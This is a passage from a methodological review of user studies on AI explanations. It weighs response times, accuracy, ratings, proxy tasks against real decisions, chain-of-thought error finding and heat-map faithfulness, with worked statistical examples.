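Both teams expected that giving a concept its own name would save time, but people were 12 to 15 seconds slower with named concepts in the 2018 study and 8 to 13 seconds slower in the 2019 study. Lage and colleagues suggest that the extra lines made the rules harder to scan, or that people would rather work through one long line than two short ones.

### What this says about understanding

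The rules stayed on the screen while people answered, so a patient participant could work through them line by line. Response time in these experiments mostly measures how much work it takes to apply an explanation. It doesn't measure whether people could say afterwards what the system does, and the researchers used a different alien in every question partly to stop people from generalising.

Both teams told participants to put accuracy first and speed second, so people could deal with a harder question by taking longer. In pilot studies, the researchers instead asked for quick answers or set a time limit. Accuracy was much lower, because people preferred to answer as time ran out rather than miss the question. Accuracy therefore stayed stable in the main experiments partly because people could take as much time as they wanted.

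More recent work with rules found an effect on accuracy when the explanation was no longer in view. Saribatur, Langer and Schmid (2026), in *The Dual Role of Abstracting over the Irrelevant in Symbolic Explanations*, taught people to classify fictional flowers, mushrooms and cacti. For each kind, participants saw two examples with an explanation, then judged six new specimens without one. Some explanations merged details that led to the same conclusion, such as "water or mud" for two habitats. Others left out details that made no difference, such as spiky leaves when every flower had them. Merging details significantly improved accuracy and leaving out irrelevant ones significantly shortened answer times, so a study that recorded only one measure would have missed one of the benefits.

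### Did people simply dislike slow questions?

Lage and colleagues conclude that difficulty ratings largely follow response time, and they warn that pay could be the reason. Participants received $3 regardless of how long they took. The average was 19.42 minutes, or about $9.30 an hour, but someone who needed half an hour earned $6 an hour. People might therefore have rated a question as hard because the time it took lowered their hourly pay.

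Their own results are some evidence against this. In the new-concepts experiment with medicine, verification questions took about 16 seconds longer than simulation questions, but people rated the two almost equally hard (a difference of 0.07 points). People answered counterfactual questions about 8 seconds faster than verification questions, yet rated them harder and got fewer of them right. Both of these question types had two possible answers, so different odds of guessing correctly can't explain this.

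So the ratings seem to partly reflect the chance of being wrong, even though participants gave them before learning the result. This partly answers the worry that difficulty ratings only reflect performance when people already know how they did. But participants learned whether they were right after each rating, so they could have noticed during the session that they tended to get counterfactual questions wrong.

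There is a similar mismatch in the 2018 data. In the medicine setting, each new concept added 4.6 seconds, but the rating hardly changed.

### What a slow or a fast answer can mean

A slow answer can come from someone who is lost or from someone who is checking carefully. Both probably occurred in the 2018 experiments. More lines made people slower and less accurate. More new concepts also made people slower, but more accurate. In medicine, accuracy rose by about 4 points per concept, a statistically significant increase. Narayanan and colleagues suggest that some kinds of complexity push people into more careful thinking. The increase did not reappear in 2019, so it may not be a general effect. Still, someone looking only at the 2018 response times would have concluded that both changes made the explanation worse.

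Fast answers are no easier to interpret. They can reflect insight or a guess, or mean that someone skipped the explanation because they thought they already knew the answer. In the Ms. Pac-Man study, Towers and colleagues found that participants who spent more time answering in total tended to be more accurate, with a correlation of 0.325. The relationship is weak, with time accounting for about a tenth of the variation in accuracy, but it is the opposite of what one would expect if slowness meant confusion.

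### Counting only the correct answers

Narayanan, Lage and their colleagues calculated response times from correct answers only. The usual reason is that the time spent on a wrong answer is hard to interpret, since the person may have quickly given up. A correct answer is more likely to come from someone who worked through the rules.

But this creates a bias like the one from the exclusions in the online MNIST experiment, because the people who struggle most with hard questions drop out of the average. If those people were slow, the average understates how much the harder explanation slowed people down.

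Lucky guesses also stay in the average time for correct answers, and two-choice questions can produce many of them. Suppose 60% of people work out the answer to an easy question in 36 seconds, and the rest guess in 8 seconds. Half of the guesses are right, so accuracy is 80% and the average time for correct answers is 29 seconds. On a harder question, only 20% work out the answer, in 45 seconds, and the rest again guess in 8 seconds. Accuracy is now 60%, but two-thirds of the correct answers are guesses, so the average time falls to about 20 seconds and the harder question looks quicker, even though the people who worked it out took longer.

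This is probably not a serious problem when comparing simple and complex rules in the 2019 experiments, because accuracy was similar for both and the screening removed many people who would have guessed. It is a bigger concern when comparing tasks, because a guess had a 50% chance of being correct in verification but would rarely succeed in simulation, where people had to tick a suitable combination of boxes.

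Another common approach is to combine time and accuracy into a single score. The oldest such measure, according to *Further Tests of the Utility of Integrated Speed-Accuracy Measures in Task Switching*, is the inverse efficiency score:

score = average time for correct answers / share of answers that are correct

A lower score is meant to indicate better performance. For example, a person who takes 20 seconds to answer two-choice questions and gets 80% right has a score of 20/0.8 = 25 seconds. A person who guesses every time, takes 12 seconds and gets 50% right has a score of 12/0.5 = 24 seconds, and so looks slightly more efficient despite having understood nothing.

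The formula gives credit for lucky guesses. Subtracting chance first would fix this example. With two options, 80% correct corresponds to knowing the answer 60% of the time, so the first person's score becomes 20/0.6, or about 33 seconds. The guesser never knows the answer and gets no finite score. However, the corrected score is very unstable for anyone who performs only slightly better than chance.

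Weighting speed against accuracy is also a problem. In experiments on people's sense of number, *A Systematic Investigation of Accuracy and Response Time Based Measures* found that the inverse efficiency score mainly reflected response time. It recommends scaling time and accuracy by how much each varies in the sample, then averaging them. This balances the two measures but doesn't account for guessing. The two people above would tie if they were the whole sample. It seems better to report time and accuracy separately, next to the accuracy expected from guessing.

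### Time spent on the explanation itself

The times so far cover the whole answer, including reading the question and thinking about it. To find out whether people used an explanation, a researcher could instead measure how long they looked at it. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025) came close to this by splitting each decision into two steps. Participants first used data such as grades and unpaid fees to predict whether a university student would graduate or drop out. They then saw an AI system's prediction and made a final choice. The time for the final choice covers looking at the AI's prediction, reading any explanation and deciding.

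The analysis includes 283 people, each of whom judged 15 students. One group saw no explanations. The others saw which facts had influenced the AI's prediction, shown as coloured highlights in the data table, as a bar chart, or as text. The AI was right in 11 of the 15 cases.

People often barely looked at the explanations. The median time for the final choice was 5.9 seconds, and 44.8% of choices took less than 5 seconds. A sample text explanation is more than 200 words long, too long to read properly in that time. In the second round of the study, the researchers hid an instruction inside one explanation telling people to choose the wrong option. Of the participants who had passed an ordinary attention check, 87% missed it.

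Spillner and colleagues first took this to mean that hardly anyone had made a serious effort, but the scores did not support that. Accuracy rose from 65.5% on the first choice to 72.3% on the final one, and people who decided quickly did no worse:

| Time for the final choice | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
| under 2 seconds | 75.1% |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 73.3% |
| 5 to 20 seconds | 72.7% |
| over 20 seconds | 66.8% |

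The most likely explanation is that people read when they had a reason to. They took about half as long when the AI agreed with their first choice as when it disagreed. The hidden instruction was in the easiest case, where every participant had already chosen correctly and the AI agreed, so they had little reason to read on. Difficult cases probably also produced more of the long times, which would explain the lower accuracy in the bottom row. People could also get a decent score without reading, since copying the AI every time would have given them 73%.

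Spending more time with an explanation did not clearly mean that people used it better, either. Compared with having no explanation, people took 1.9 times as long with highlights, 3.2 times as long with the bar chart and 4 times as long with the text. Much of this is because text takes longer to read. The text was also the most persuasive format, but this did not clearly help people. When the AI disagreed with them, people with no previous experience of AI who saw the text switched to the AI's answer 77% of the time when it was right and 73% of the time when it was wrong. These percentages come from small subgroups that the researchers did not test separately, but they provide no evidence that the extra reading helped people spot the AI's mistakes.

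*Learning from How Users Interpret* (Munduku and Negre, November 2026) found almost the reverse pattern, with large differences in accuracy and hardly any in time. Munduku and Negre gave 122 people explanations for four recommendations, such as a film or a concert. Each explanation had six short sentences, and only their order varied. The order came from what the participant had emphasised in earlier written answers, from another participant's answers, from everyone else's answers combined, or from a language model that had the participant's profile.

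People read the explanation at their own pace, then clicked to remove it from the screen and continue. They then answered two multiple-choice questions about its content and rated, among other things, how strongly they agreed that they had understood it.

| Source of the sentence order | Median display time | User accuracy | Fully agreed that they understood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own earlier answers | 38.2 s | 86.5% | 63.1% |
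| Another participant | 39.8 s | 66.0% | 32.8% |
| Everyone else combined | 42.2 s | 63.9% | 34.4% |
| Language model with own profile | 40.6 s | 73.0% | 44.3% |

The median times differ by only 4 seconds, while accuracy differs by more than 22 percentage points. The middle half of participants in the best condition took 28 to 50 seconds, so an individual's time would be a very poor guide to which version they had seen. The sense-making rating, which people gave right after the questions, separated the best version from the others much more clearly.

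Munduku and Negre measured display time from the moment the explanation appeared until the participant clicked. They do not treat it as a measure of attention, because it includes any time the person was not reading. They report the medians only as description and did not exclude anyone for being unusually fast or slow. They left time out of their main model of accuracy because the order of the sentences could change how long people read. If a clearer order saves time, adjusting for time would remove part of the effect they wanted to measure.

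A 20-point rise in accuracy from reordering six sentences of about a dozen words each is surprising and needs replication. Participants answered the questions after the explanation had disappeared, so their accuracy depended on memory as well as understanding.

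## Simplified tasks and real decisions: do ratings and scores carry over?

Researchers test AI explanations with artificial proxy tasks, such as checking an alien's menu or rebuilding a picture with sliders, in the hope that explanations that do well in them will also help people make real decisions. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* by evaluating two styles of explanation with both a proxy task and a decision. People preferred one style in the proxy task and the other when they made decisions. The style they preferred for decisions was less helpful for catching the AI's mistakes.

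### The same plates, two questions

Participants saw 24 photographs of plates of food. The question was always whether fat made up at least a certain percentage of the nutrients on the plate. The researchers scripted the AI's answers and made it fail on six of the 24 plates.

In the proxy task, a form of forward simulation, participants saw the true fat content and predicted what the AI would decide. In the decision task, they saw the AI's recommendation instead and gave their own answer.

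One style of explanation showed four other plates of food that the AI considered similar. Buçinca and colleagues call it inductive, because the reader has to draw a conclusion from examples. The other, which they call deductive, listed the main ingredients the AI had recognised. Both could expose a mistake. In one case, the examples revealed that the AI had mistaken churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce. In another, the ingredient list revealed that it had mistaken apples and beets for avocados and bacon.

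The researchers recruited participants through Mechanical Turk and kept 183 people for the proxy task and 102 for the decision task. Everyone in the proxy task and 65 people in the decision task saw both explanation styles, in blocks of 12 questions. Of the others in the decision task, 19 saw recommendations without explanations and 18 had no AI help.

| When | Proxy task | Decision task |
|---|---|---|
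| Every question | Were the examples or ingredients appropriate? (yes/no) | "I understand how the AI made this recommendation" |
| Every four questions | Mental demand of understanding the AI | Trust |
| After each block | Trust | Helpfulness |
| End of study | Which AI they trusted more, preferred and found more demanding | Which AI they trusted more, preferred, understood better and found more helpful |

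### Which style won

| | Examples | Ingredient lists |
|---|---|---|
| **Proxy task** | | |
| User accuracy | 64% | 64% |
| User accuracy when the explanation was wrong | 40% | 41% |
| Trust (1–5) | 3.55 | 3.40 |
| Preferred by | 62% | 38% |
| **Decision task** | | |
| User accuracy when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| User accuracy when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |
| Trust (1–5) | 3.44 | 3.68 |
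| Preferred by | 37% | 63% |

Results from the proxy task did not predict results from the decision task. The evidence for this is good for preference and trust. A gap as large as that between 62% and 37% would arise by chance well under 1% of the time, and Buçinca and colleagues got the same main results when they repeated both experiments. The trust ratings came at different points in the two tasks, but participants made the final choice between the two AIs at the end of both, so timing can't explain why that choice reversed.

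The evidence about accuracy is weaker. Neither the proxy task nor the decision task showed a significant difference in overall accuracy between the styles. In the decision task, accuracy differed only on the plates where the AI was wrong. The proxy task was also a weak test of whether people used the explanations. Since the true fat content was on the screen, someone who always predicted that the AI would be right would have scored 75%, well above the average of 64%. A better proxy task might have told us more about accuracy in the decision task.

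Within the decision task alone, ratings did not predict performance. People trusted and preferred the ingredient lists, but the examples helped them overrule more of the AI's mistakes. Their sense-making ratings after each question did not differ between the styles.

Ratings did agree with accuracy when explanations were compared with no explanations. People who saw either kind of explanation gave higher ratings for trust (3.56 against 3.17), helpfulness (3.78 against 3.26) and understanding (3.84 against 3.67) than people who saw only recommendations, and they were also more accurate (74% against 68%). The accuracy gain is less certain than its p-value of 0.02 suggests, because the test appears to treat 2,016 answers from 84 people as independent. Still, ratings may be useful for comparing an explanation with no explanation, even if they can't show which of two explanations is better.

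### Why the preference may have reversed

Buçinca and colleagues think the reason is attention. The proxy task makes people study the explanation, and there they preferred the style that took less thought. They rated the ingredient lists slightly more demanding, at 2.94 out of 5 against 2.79 for the other style. In the decision task, people could skip the explanation and follow the recommendation. The researchers suspect that many did this with the ingredient lists, and that the lists may also have made the AI look more competent.

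This fits Spillner and colleagues' finding that people look only briefly at explanations when looking is optional. But Buçinca and colleagues did not ask about mental demand in the decision task, so they could not check whether the lists felt harder there too.

Their think-aloud study offers some support. Eleven people, mostly graduate students, did the decision task while describing their thoughts. Eight preferred the examples and ten found them easier to understand, which matches the results of the proxy task rather than those of the silent decision task. Having to talk about the explanations may have made people read them. The students also differed from the online workers in other ways, so this evidence is only suggestive. If talking did have this effect, the think-aloud sessions in the slider study may also have made people engage more than they otherwise would.

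Many of the eleven participants said examples made mistakes easier to spot, yet they agreed with the AI's wrong recommendations more often when those came with examples. Some had not noticed that the plate in question differed from the four similar ones.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), a follow-up study, found that the meaning of a rating can depend on whether the AI is right. It analysed data from 199 people who had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrates in a meal and replace it. When the AI was wrong, people who saw its suggestion and explanation straight away found the right ingredient 8% of the time, compared with 49% for people working alone. Designs that encouraged people to think first, for instance by making them wait 30 seconds for the AI, raised the figure from 8% to 27%.

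After each block, participants rated their trust in the AI, whether they would like to use it often, and how difficult the task was. On questions where the AI was wrong, people who gave higher trust and preference ratings tended to do worse. People who found the task difficult did worse when the AI was right, but were better at finding the ingredient when the AI was wrong. In the slider and guessing tasks, high difficulty ratings usually went with low accuracy, but when an AI offers answers, people can also find a task difficult because they are checking those answers.

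### Is the real task real?

In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction*, Ross and colleagues replied with the objection already mentioned, that people can do well at a practical task without understanding, and added that a study's "real" task is usually a proxy too. On this view, Buçinca and colleagues found only that one proxy did not predict another. Elena Glassman is an author of both papers, so the disagreement is mainly about what to measure, not between rival camps.

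A good score in this study's task is weak evidence that anyone understood the AI. Someone who copied the AI's answer for every plate would have scored 75%, slightly more than people who saw explanations did. People without any help scored 46% on a question with two options, about what guessing would give.

The second part is also convincing. The participants were online workers judging photographs, with an AI designed to get a quarter of them wrong. Even a study with professionals can be further from real use than it looks. In an earlier study by Jesus and colleagues, three fraud analysts reviewed real online purchases, and explanations significantly improved their accuracy. Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022) tested the same analysts again, with new purchases and conditions closer to their job, in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable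 ML Methods*.

In the earlier study, half of the purchases were fraudulent, while the real rate among purchases sent for review was 15%. In the new study, Amarasinghe and colleagues used the real rate and let analysts pass doubtful cases to a senior colleague, as they normally could. Instead of accuracy, they measured the share of possible revenue lost through wrong decisions, since approving a large fraud costs a shop more than blocking a small sale. Under these conditions, they found no evidence that the explanations helped. Because several things changed at once, it is unclear which mattered most.

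This supports Ross and colleagues' point that a real task can easily turn out to be a proxy, but it is no reason to rely on simpler tasks. If changing the fraud rate and the scoring can remove a benefit, results from a much more artificial task are even less likely to carry over. A survey of user studies by Rong, Leemann and colleagues, *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), also concluded that the link between proxy tasks and real applications was still unclear.

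The slider task also doesn't test whether people would choose to engage with an explanation, which Buçinca and colleagues consider decisive. Its designers built the explanation into the task so that people could not ignore it. That makes sense for finding out whether people *can* understand a model, but an explanation could do very well with sliders and still go unread in a hospital.

A proxy task can provide evidence of understanding, and Ross and colleagues are right that a decision task is no substitute for it. But a proxy task can't show that people will make better decisions, and a preference expressed during one seems to be particularly poor evidence that they will.

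### When finding errors is the purpose

A proxy task is closer to the real task when people use an explanation to check an AI's work. Language models often write out their reasoning step by step, known as a chain of thought, and a user may want to know whether it contains a mistake. A study that asks participants to find the mistake then tests what the user wants to do.

*Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) compared four ways of presenting a language model's reasoning. The analysis includes 125 people, mainly undergraduates, who each saw ten solutions to school maths problems in one of the four formats. They judged whether each solution was correct and, if not, named the faulty step. Nine of the ten solutions contained a planted error, each of a different type, such as a miscalculation or a missing step.

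The formats were plain text, text split into highlighted steps, pseudo-code that participants could step through like a program, and a diagram linking each quantity to the ones it came from. The end-of-study questionnaire used seven-point scales.

| Format | Correct verdicts | Faulty step found | Time per solution | Highest questionnaire rating for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 s | none |
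| Highlighted steps | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 s | future use |
| Pseudo-code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 s | engagement |
| Diagram | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 s | understanding, finding errors, satisfaction |

The measures agree fairly well about the best and worst formats, but not about the two in between. Highlighted steps, like plain text, got low ratings on the questions about understanding and finding errors. But people who used highlighted steps found the faulty step 13 percentage points more often than people with plain text, and almost as often as people with pseudo-code. Someone choosing a format from the questionnaire might have rejected a useful one. Each person saw only one format, so the ratings also don't show what people would choose after trying several.

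A participant who called every solution wrong would have scored 90% on the verdicts, more than the average for any format. Higher accuracy could therefore partly reflect greater suspicion, and each person saw only one correct solution, so there is little data on false alarms. Finding the faulty step is better evidence, because the solutions had four to seven steps and a participant couldn't identify the wrong one through suspicion alone.

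The statistics also contain mistakes. Zhou and colleagues report the same result, H(3) = 13.12, for verdicts, error location and time, which is not credible for three different measures. One follow-up test on error location gives U = 300.8, but U must be a whole number or end in .5. In the other follow-up tests, the interactive formats did better on verdicts and error location, and no two formats differed significantly in time. The advantage of the diagram over plain text is large enough to take seriously, but the smaller differences need replication.

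In a study with a more balanced set of solutions, higher ratings did not come with higher accuracy. Schröppel (2026), in *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, gave 80 people two correct and two incorrect solutions each. One group saw ordinary reasoning, and the other saw it split into self-contained steps with clickable links between them. In the final survey, the group with the structured version rated it easier to use (6.09 against 5.69 out of 7) and more useful (5.83 against 5.43). But they judged 62% of the solutions correctly, against 68% for ordinary reasoning. The difference in accuracy is not significant, and it doesn't suggest that the structure helped. The structured version was about three times as long, which may have cancelled out its benefits.

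In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026), 50 people each looked at six reasoning formats. A format that states a plan before carrying it out narrowly won the vote for overall preference at the end, 13 to 11. But people found its planted errors only 57.1% of the time, compared with 95.5% for ordinary step-by-step reasoning.

Ratings of each format during the session were a better guide to which format performed best, since ordinary reasoning also came first for ease of understanding, at 4.12 out of 5. They were less reliable for ranking the other formats. A format that breaks the problem into smaller questions was second best for finding errors (90.5%) but second worst for ease (3.28). It also had the most false alarms, 20.8% against 7.7% for ordinary reasoning, although those percentages would match counts as small as five out of 24 and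 two out of 26.

Some studies still rely on ratings alone. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) describes a tool that marks suspicious steps in long chains of reasoning. Sixteen people tried it on two cases and gave it 6.25 out of 7 for locating errors. The study had no comparison group and did not report how many errors the participants found. In a separate technical test, fewer than a third of the steps the tool marked were wrong, so it would have been especially useful to know whether users could tell which ones were wrong.

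### Accuracy at what?

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, propose valuing an explanation by how much it improves a specified decision. Researchers have to state what people can do, what the truth might be, and how good or bad each action would be in each case. They then compare people who have the explanation with people who have all the same information except the explanation, including the AI's answer. Without that second group, researchers can mistake the benefit of the AI's answer for a benefit of the explanation.

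An explanation computed only from the AI's input and output contains nothing new for an ideal reasoner who already has both. Guo and colleagues prove this, and it means that such explanations can only help by getting people to make better use of information they already have. The most that any explanation could add is therefore

room for improvement = best score using all the information − best score using none of it

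The second term is the score someone would get by always giving the answer most likely to be correct, without looking at the individual cases. For the verdicts in the study by Zhou and colleagues, that score is 90%, leaving at most 10 percentage points for judging individual solutions. In Schröppel's balanced set it is 50%, leaving up to 50 points. A researcher can calculate these limits before recruiting anyone.

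Which explanation format scores higher can also depend on how many of the solutions are wrong. Suppose that with format A people catch 90% of wrong solutions but also reject 20% of correct ones, while with format B they catch 60% and reject 5%. If nine in ten solutions are wrong, accuracy is 89% with A and 63.5% with B. But the language model in Schröppel's study solved about 95% of such problems, and at that rate accuracy is 80.5% with A and about 93% with B. B would still be the worse choice if a missed error does far more harm than a needless check, so the score also has to weight the two kinds of mistake by their consequences.

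The same calculation applies to the plates of food. Examples raised accuracy by 15 points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by 3 when it was right, so at face value they improve decisions overall only if the AI is right less than about 83% of the time. If studies report accuracy separately for right and wrong AI answers, readers can repeat the calculation for their own system.

A study that claims an explanation improves decisions has to measure how accurately users make those decisions, with a realistic mix of cases and the freedom to ignore the explanation. Testing whether people understand the system requires a task they can't pass by copying the AI or rejecting all its answers, such as naming the step where its reasoning went wrong.

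## Explanations made wrong by known amounts: ratings against prediction

Researchers who study real explanation methods seldom know exactly how faithful each explanation is, and explanations that differ in faithfulness usually look different too. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) avoided both problems by making heat maps that were wrong by known amounts but otherwise looked alike. They had 200 people use these heat maps to predict an AI system's decisions. Their term "correctness" means the same as "faithfulness" in this report.

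Less faithful heat maps led to worse predictions. They also lowered ratings, but by less, and in three of the four groups the ratings were mostly unrelated to how well people predicted. A short test on which most people could only guess would produce much of this result anyway, so it is limited evidence against ratings.

### Finding a bump in a random line

Each question showed a wavy line of 200 points with a heat map over it, and participants predicted whether the AI would label the line Class A or Class B. The researchers built each line from a random walk, which moves up or down by a small random amount at every point, and a single bump, 30 points wide, at a random position. A line with an upward bump belonged to Class A and a line with a downward bump to Class B. The heat map was supposed to highlight the bump.

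The AI was simulated. The researchers set the class when they generated each line and presented that class as the AI's decision, so they knew the true reason for every decision.

Participants could not draw on outside knowledge, because the lines had no labels or units and did not represent anything. The random walk produced peaks and valleys about as large as the bump, which made the bump hard to pick out by eye. The heat map showed where the bump was but not whether it pointed up or down, and the bump's position was unrelated to the class. To predict well, a participant needed the heat map to find the bump and the rule to know what its shape meant. There was no AI answer to copy, unlike in the food study by Buçinca and colleagues.

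The researchers made heat maps less faithful by sliding the highlighted region in a random direction, left or right. The region overlapped the true bump by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%. All the heat maps, including the fully faithful ones, contained the same kind of noise and smoothing so that they resembled the output of a real explanation method.

The participants were UK and US residents with at least a bachelor's degree, recruited online. Each saw only one level of faithfulness. They first answered 20 training questions, learning the AI's decision after each one, and then 20 test questions without feedback. In both phases half the lines were Class A, so someone guessing would get about 50% right. In a final survey, participants described the pattern they thought the AI used and rated five statements about the explanations. The median participant finished in just over 12 minutes.

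### How far accuracy fell

| Overlap with the true bump | People | Mean user accuracy on the test | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | .690 | .237 |
| 85% | 51 | .625 | .179 |
| 70% | 50 | .544 | .131 |
| 55% | 48 | .525 | .125 |

Before collecting any data, Baer and colleagues planned five comparisons and decided that a drop in accuracy of .10, or two extra mistakes in 20 questions, would matter. For each comparison, they tested whether accuracy had fallen at all and whether they could rule out a drop of .10 or more. If neither test gave a clear answer, they called the result inconclusive.

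| Comparison | Change in accuracy | 95% interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% to 85% | −.066 | −.148 to .017 | inconclusive |
| 100% to 70% | −.146 | −.222 to −.070 | meaningful drop |
| 100% to 55% | −.165 | −.240 to −.090 | meaningful drop |
| 85% to 70% | −.081 | −.142 to −.019 | meaningful drop |
| 70% to 55% | −.019 | −.070 to .032 | no meaningful drop |

Baer and colleagues think these results point to a threshold somewhere between 70% and 100%, below which further errors in the explanation make little difference, but a steady decline that stops at the level of guessing would produce the same table. People in the 70% group were already within five points of guessing, so a further drop of ten points was possible only if the 55% group did worse than chance. The first two drops, .066 and .081, are also about the same size, which fits a steady decline.

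Accuracy may have reached the level of guessing so soon because of the way the heat maps went wrong. At 55% overlap, the highlighted region has moved by nearly half its width. If the bump peaks near its middle, the region now covers one side of the bump and some irrelevant line next to it. A rising line inside the region could then be the first half of an upward bump or the second half of a downward one, which belong to opposite classes. So a heat map that is 55% right by this measure can be almost useless to someone who looks only at the highlighted part. At 85% overlap, most of the bump is still inside the region and its direction is easier to see. Other kinds of error, such as faint highlights scattered over the whole line, might do less damage at the same overlap.

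The averages also don't show how much participants differed. With fully faithful heat maps, 23 of the 51 participants got at least 16 of the 20 test questions right. Someone guessing would do this about 0.6% of the time, so nearly all of them had learned something. Given the overall mean, the other 28 must have averaged 60% or less. In the 70% and 55% groups, nobody scored above 75%. Less faithful heat maps therefore mainly reduced the number of people who caught on.

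People in the 100% group who caught on seem to have done so quickly. By the seventh training question, the group's running average was clearly above 50%, and it stayed there. The other groups' averages never clearly rose above chance during training, although the 85% group beat chance in the test. A running average includes everyone's early guesses, so it may not show that some people learned late.

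It is unclear why more than half the people with perfect heat maps did not catch on. Some may not have understood what a heat map was for. In their written answers, 23 people across the four groups, including six in the 100% group, described only the highlighted areas, not the line underneath. Every participant saw some kind of heat map, so the study can't show how much even the faithful ones helped compared with none.

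### What the Explanation Satisfaction Scale asks

The five statements came from the Explanation Satisfaction Scale, one of the most widely used questionnaires in explainable AI. Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *Metrics for Explainable AI*, developed it to measure how far users feel they understand a system after receiving an explanation. The same team published a seven-item version in *Measures for explainable AI* (2023). On a five-point scale, users say how far they agree that:

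- they know from the explanation how the system works
- the explanation is satisfying
- it has sufficient detail
- it seems complete
- it tells them how to use the system
- it is useful to their goals
- it shows them how accurate the system is

Baer and colleagues dropped the items about using the system and about its accuracy, because neither made sense for their task.

The scale measures how satisfied people feel with an explanation. *Measures for explainable AI*, by the scale's developers, warns that people may say they are satisfied when their understanding is "piecemeal or flawed". Researchers who use the scale to measure understanding are therefore ignoring this warning.

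The satisfaction questionnaire has also had little testing. Hoffman and colleagues first asked 35 people at a meeting of explainable AI researchers whether each draft item was essential, useful or unnecessary for measuring satisfaction. This shows that experts found the items reasonable, but not how users answer them.

Hoffman and colleagues then ran a small known-difference test. Eight volunteers, students and junior researchers at the team's own institute, rated good and bad explanations of things like cruise control. The bad ones were sparse and contained irrelevant details and some false statements. Good explanations averaged 42.75 points and bad ones 30.00, with a p-value just under .08. (The published F = .455 is probably a misprint for 4.55, which gives about that p-value.) The team concluded that the scale was valid, but eight people are too few to show that, and the difference between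 the explanations was very obvious. Baer and colleagues describe the scale as not psychometrically validated, meaning that nobody has properly established what its items measure, and they treated their results from it as exploratory.

Hein, Ullrich and Diefenbach (2026) also note in *Development and validation of the TechTra Scales* that users don't always want a complete explanation. A low score on the scale's item on whether an explanation seems complete may therefore not be a complaint. In the 100% group, fewer than 35% of participants agreed that the explanations seemed complete. The low rating was fair, because even a perfect heat map didn't show whether the bump pointed up or down.

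### Five answers, one impression

The five ratings correlated at .65 to .83 with each other, but at no more than .24 with accuracy. People who found the heat maps satisfying also tended to find them detailed, complete and helpful. Five items that agree this closely would give a combined score with an internal consistency of roughly .93, which most researchers would consider excellent. A questionnaire can therefore be very consistent and still be a poor measure of what people can do.

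*Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026) found the same kind of overlap in a study of explanations for spotting fake reviews. It used separate sets of questions to measure satisfaction, trust, understandability, persuasiveness, decision support and cognitive load. Answers within each set were consistent, but many of the sets were so closely related that statistical tests could not distinguish them. The study still treated all six qualities as separate, arguing that earlier research considers them distinct. People may well distinguish trust from understanding, but a short questionnaire often seems to record one general impression several times. A paper that reports improvements in satisfaction, usefulness and clarity may therefore have found only one improvement.

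Group averages are a better way to judge these ratings, and by that measure the ratings did reasonably well. In the 100% group, 59% agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 40% in the 70% group and 37% in the 55% group. The gap between the 100% and 55% groups is larger than chance would usually produce, so the rating passes a known-difference test when the difference in faithfulness is large.

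The level of the ratings is more worrying. Roughly 18 of the 48 people in the 55% group said they understood how the AI worked, although the group as a whole predicted its decisions about as well as chance. Only two of the 48 described the right pattern. During training they had seen the AI's decision after each of 20 predictions, so most of them had plenty of evidence that they were predicting poorly. Some of those who said they understood may have meant only that they knew what a heat map shows. Even so, a researcher who had only these ratings would badly overestimate how many people could use the explanation.

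### Could a correlation have appeared at all?

When Baer and colleagues looked at each group separately, the five ratings correlated with accuracy at .28 to .43 in the 100% group. In the other groups, most correlations were close to zero. The exceptions were helpfulness ratings, at .25 in the 85% group and .22 in the 55% group, and the researchers attributed these to chance. They conclude that ratings track accuracy only when explanations are fully faithful. If so, ratings would fail when explanations are partly wrong, which is when researchers most need a warning.

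At least part of this pattern has a simpler explanation. A rating can track differences between people only if the test picks up real differences between them, and in the 70% and 55% groups the test hardly picked up any.

Suppose everyone guesses on all 20 questions. Their scores still vary, because some people are luckier than others. The standard deviation from luck alone is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 20) = 0.112

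The actual standard deviation in the 55% group was .125, which gives a variance of .0156. Luck alone would give a variance of .0125, so it would account for about 80% of the variation between people, and no questionnaire can predict that part. With only 48 participants, the remaining 20% could also be due to chance.

Reliability puts a number on this. It is the correlation one would expect between people's scores on this test and their scores on a second test of the same kind. Kadlec, Walsh and colleagues (2024), in *A measure of reliability convergence to select and optimize cognitive tasks*, show how to estimate it for right-or-wrong questions from the mean and the spread alone. For a test with n questions, a mean of p and a standard deviation of s, their formulas combine to

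reliability = n/(n − 1) × (1 − p(1 − p)/(n × s²))

For the 55% group, p(1 − p) is .525 × .475 = .249, and n × s² is 20 × .0156 = .3125. The reliability is therefore 20/19 × (1 − .249/.3125), or about .21. For the 100% group, the same calculation gives .85.

Hedge, Powell and Sumner (2017), in *The reliability paradox*, explain why a test can work well in an experiment and still be poor at ranking people. An experiment benefits when everyone in a group performs alike, because the group averages are then more precise. But if people hardly differ, small random errors are enough to scramble their order. This low reliability limits any correlation with another measure:

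observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other)

These formulas estimate what the study would have found if ratings were equally informative in every group. The table starts from a correlation of .35 in the 100% group, about the middle of the observed range, and assumes that the ratings themselves were equally reliable throughout.

| Overlap | Reliability of the accuracy score | Expected correlation, same true correlation | Expected correlation, same effect of ability on ratings |
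|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | .85 | .35 | .35 |
| 85% | .67 | .31 | .22 |
| 70% | .29 | .20 | .07 |
| 55% | .21 | .17 | .05 |

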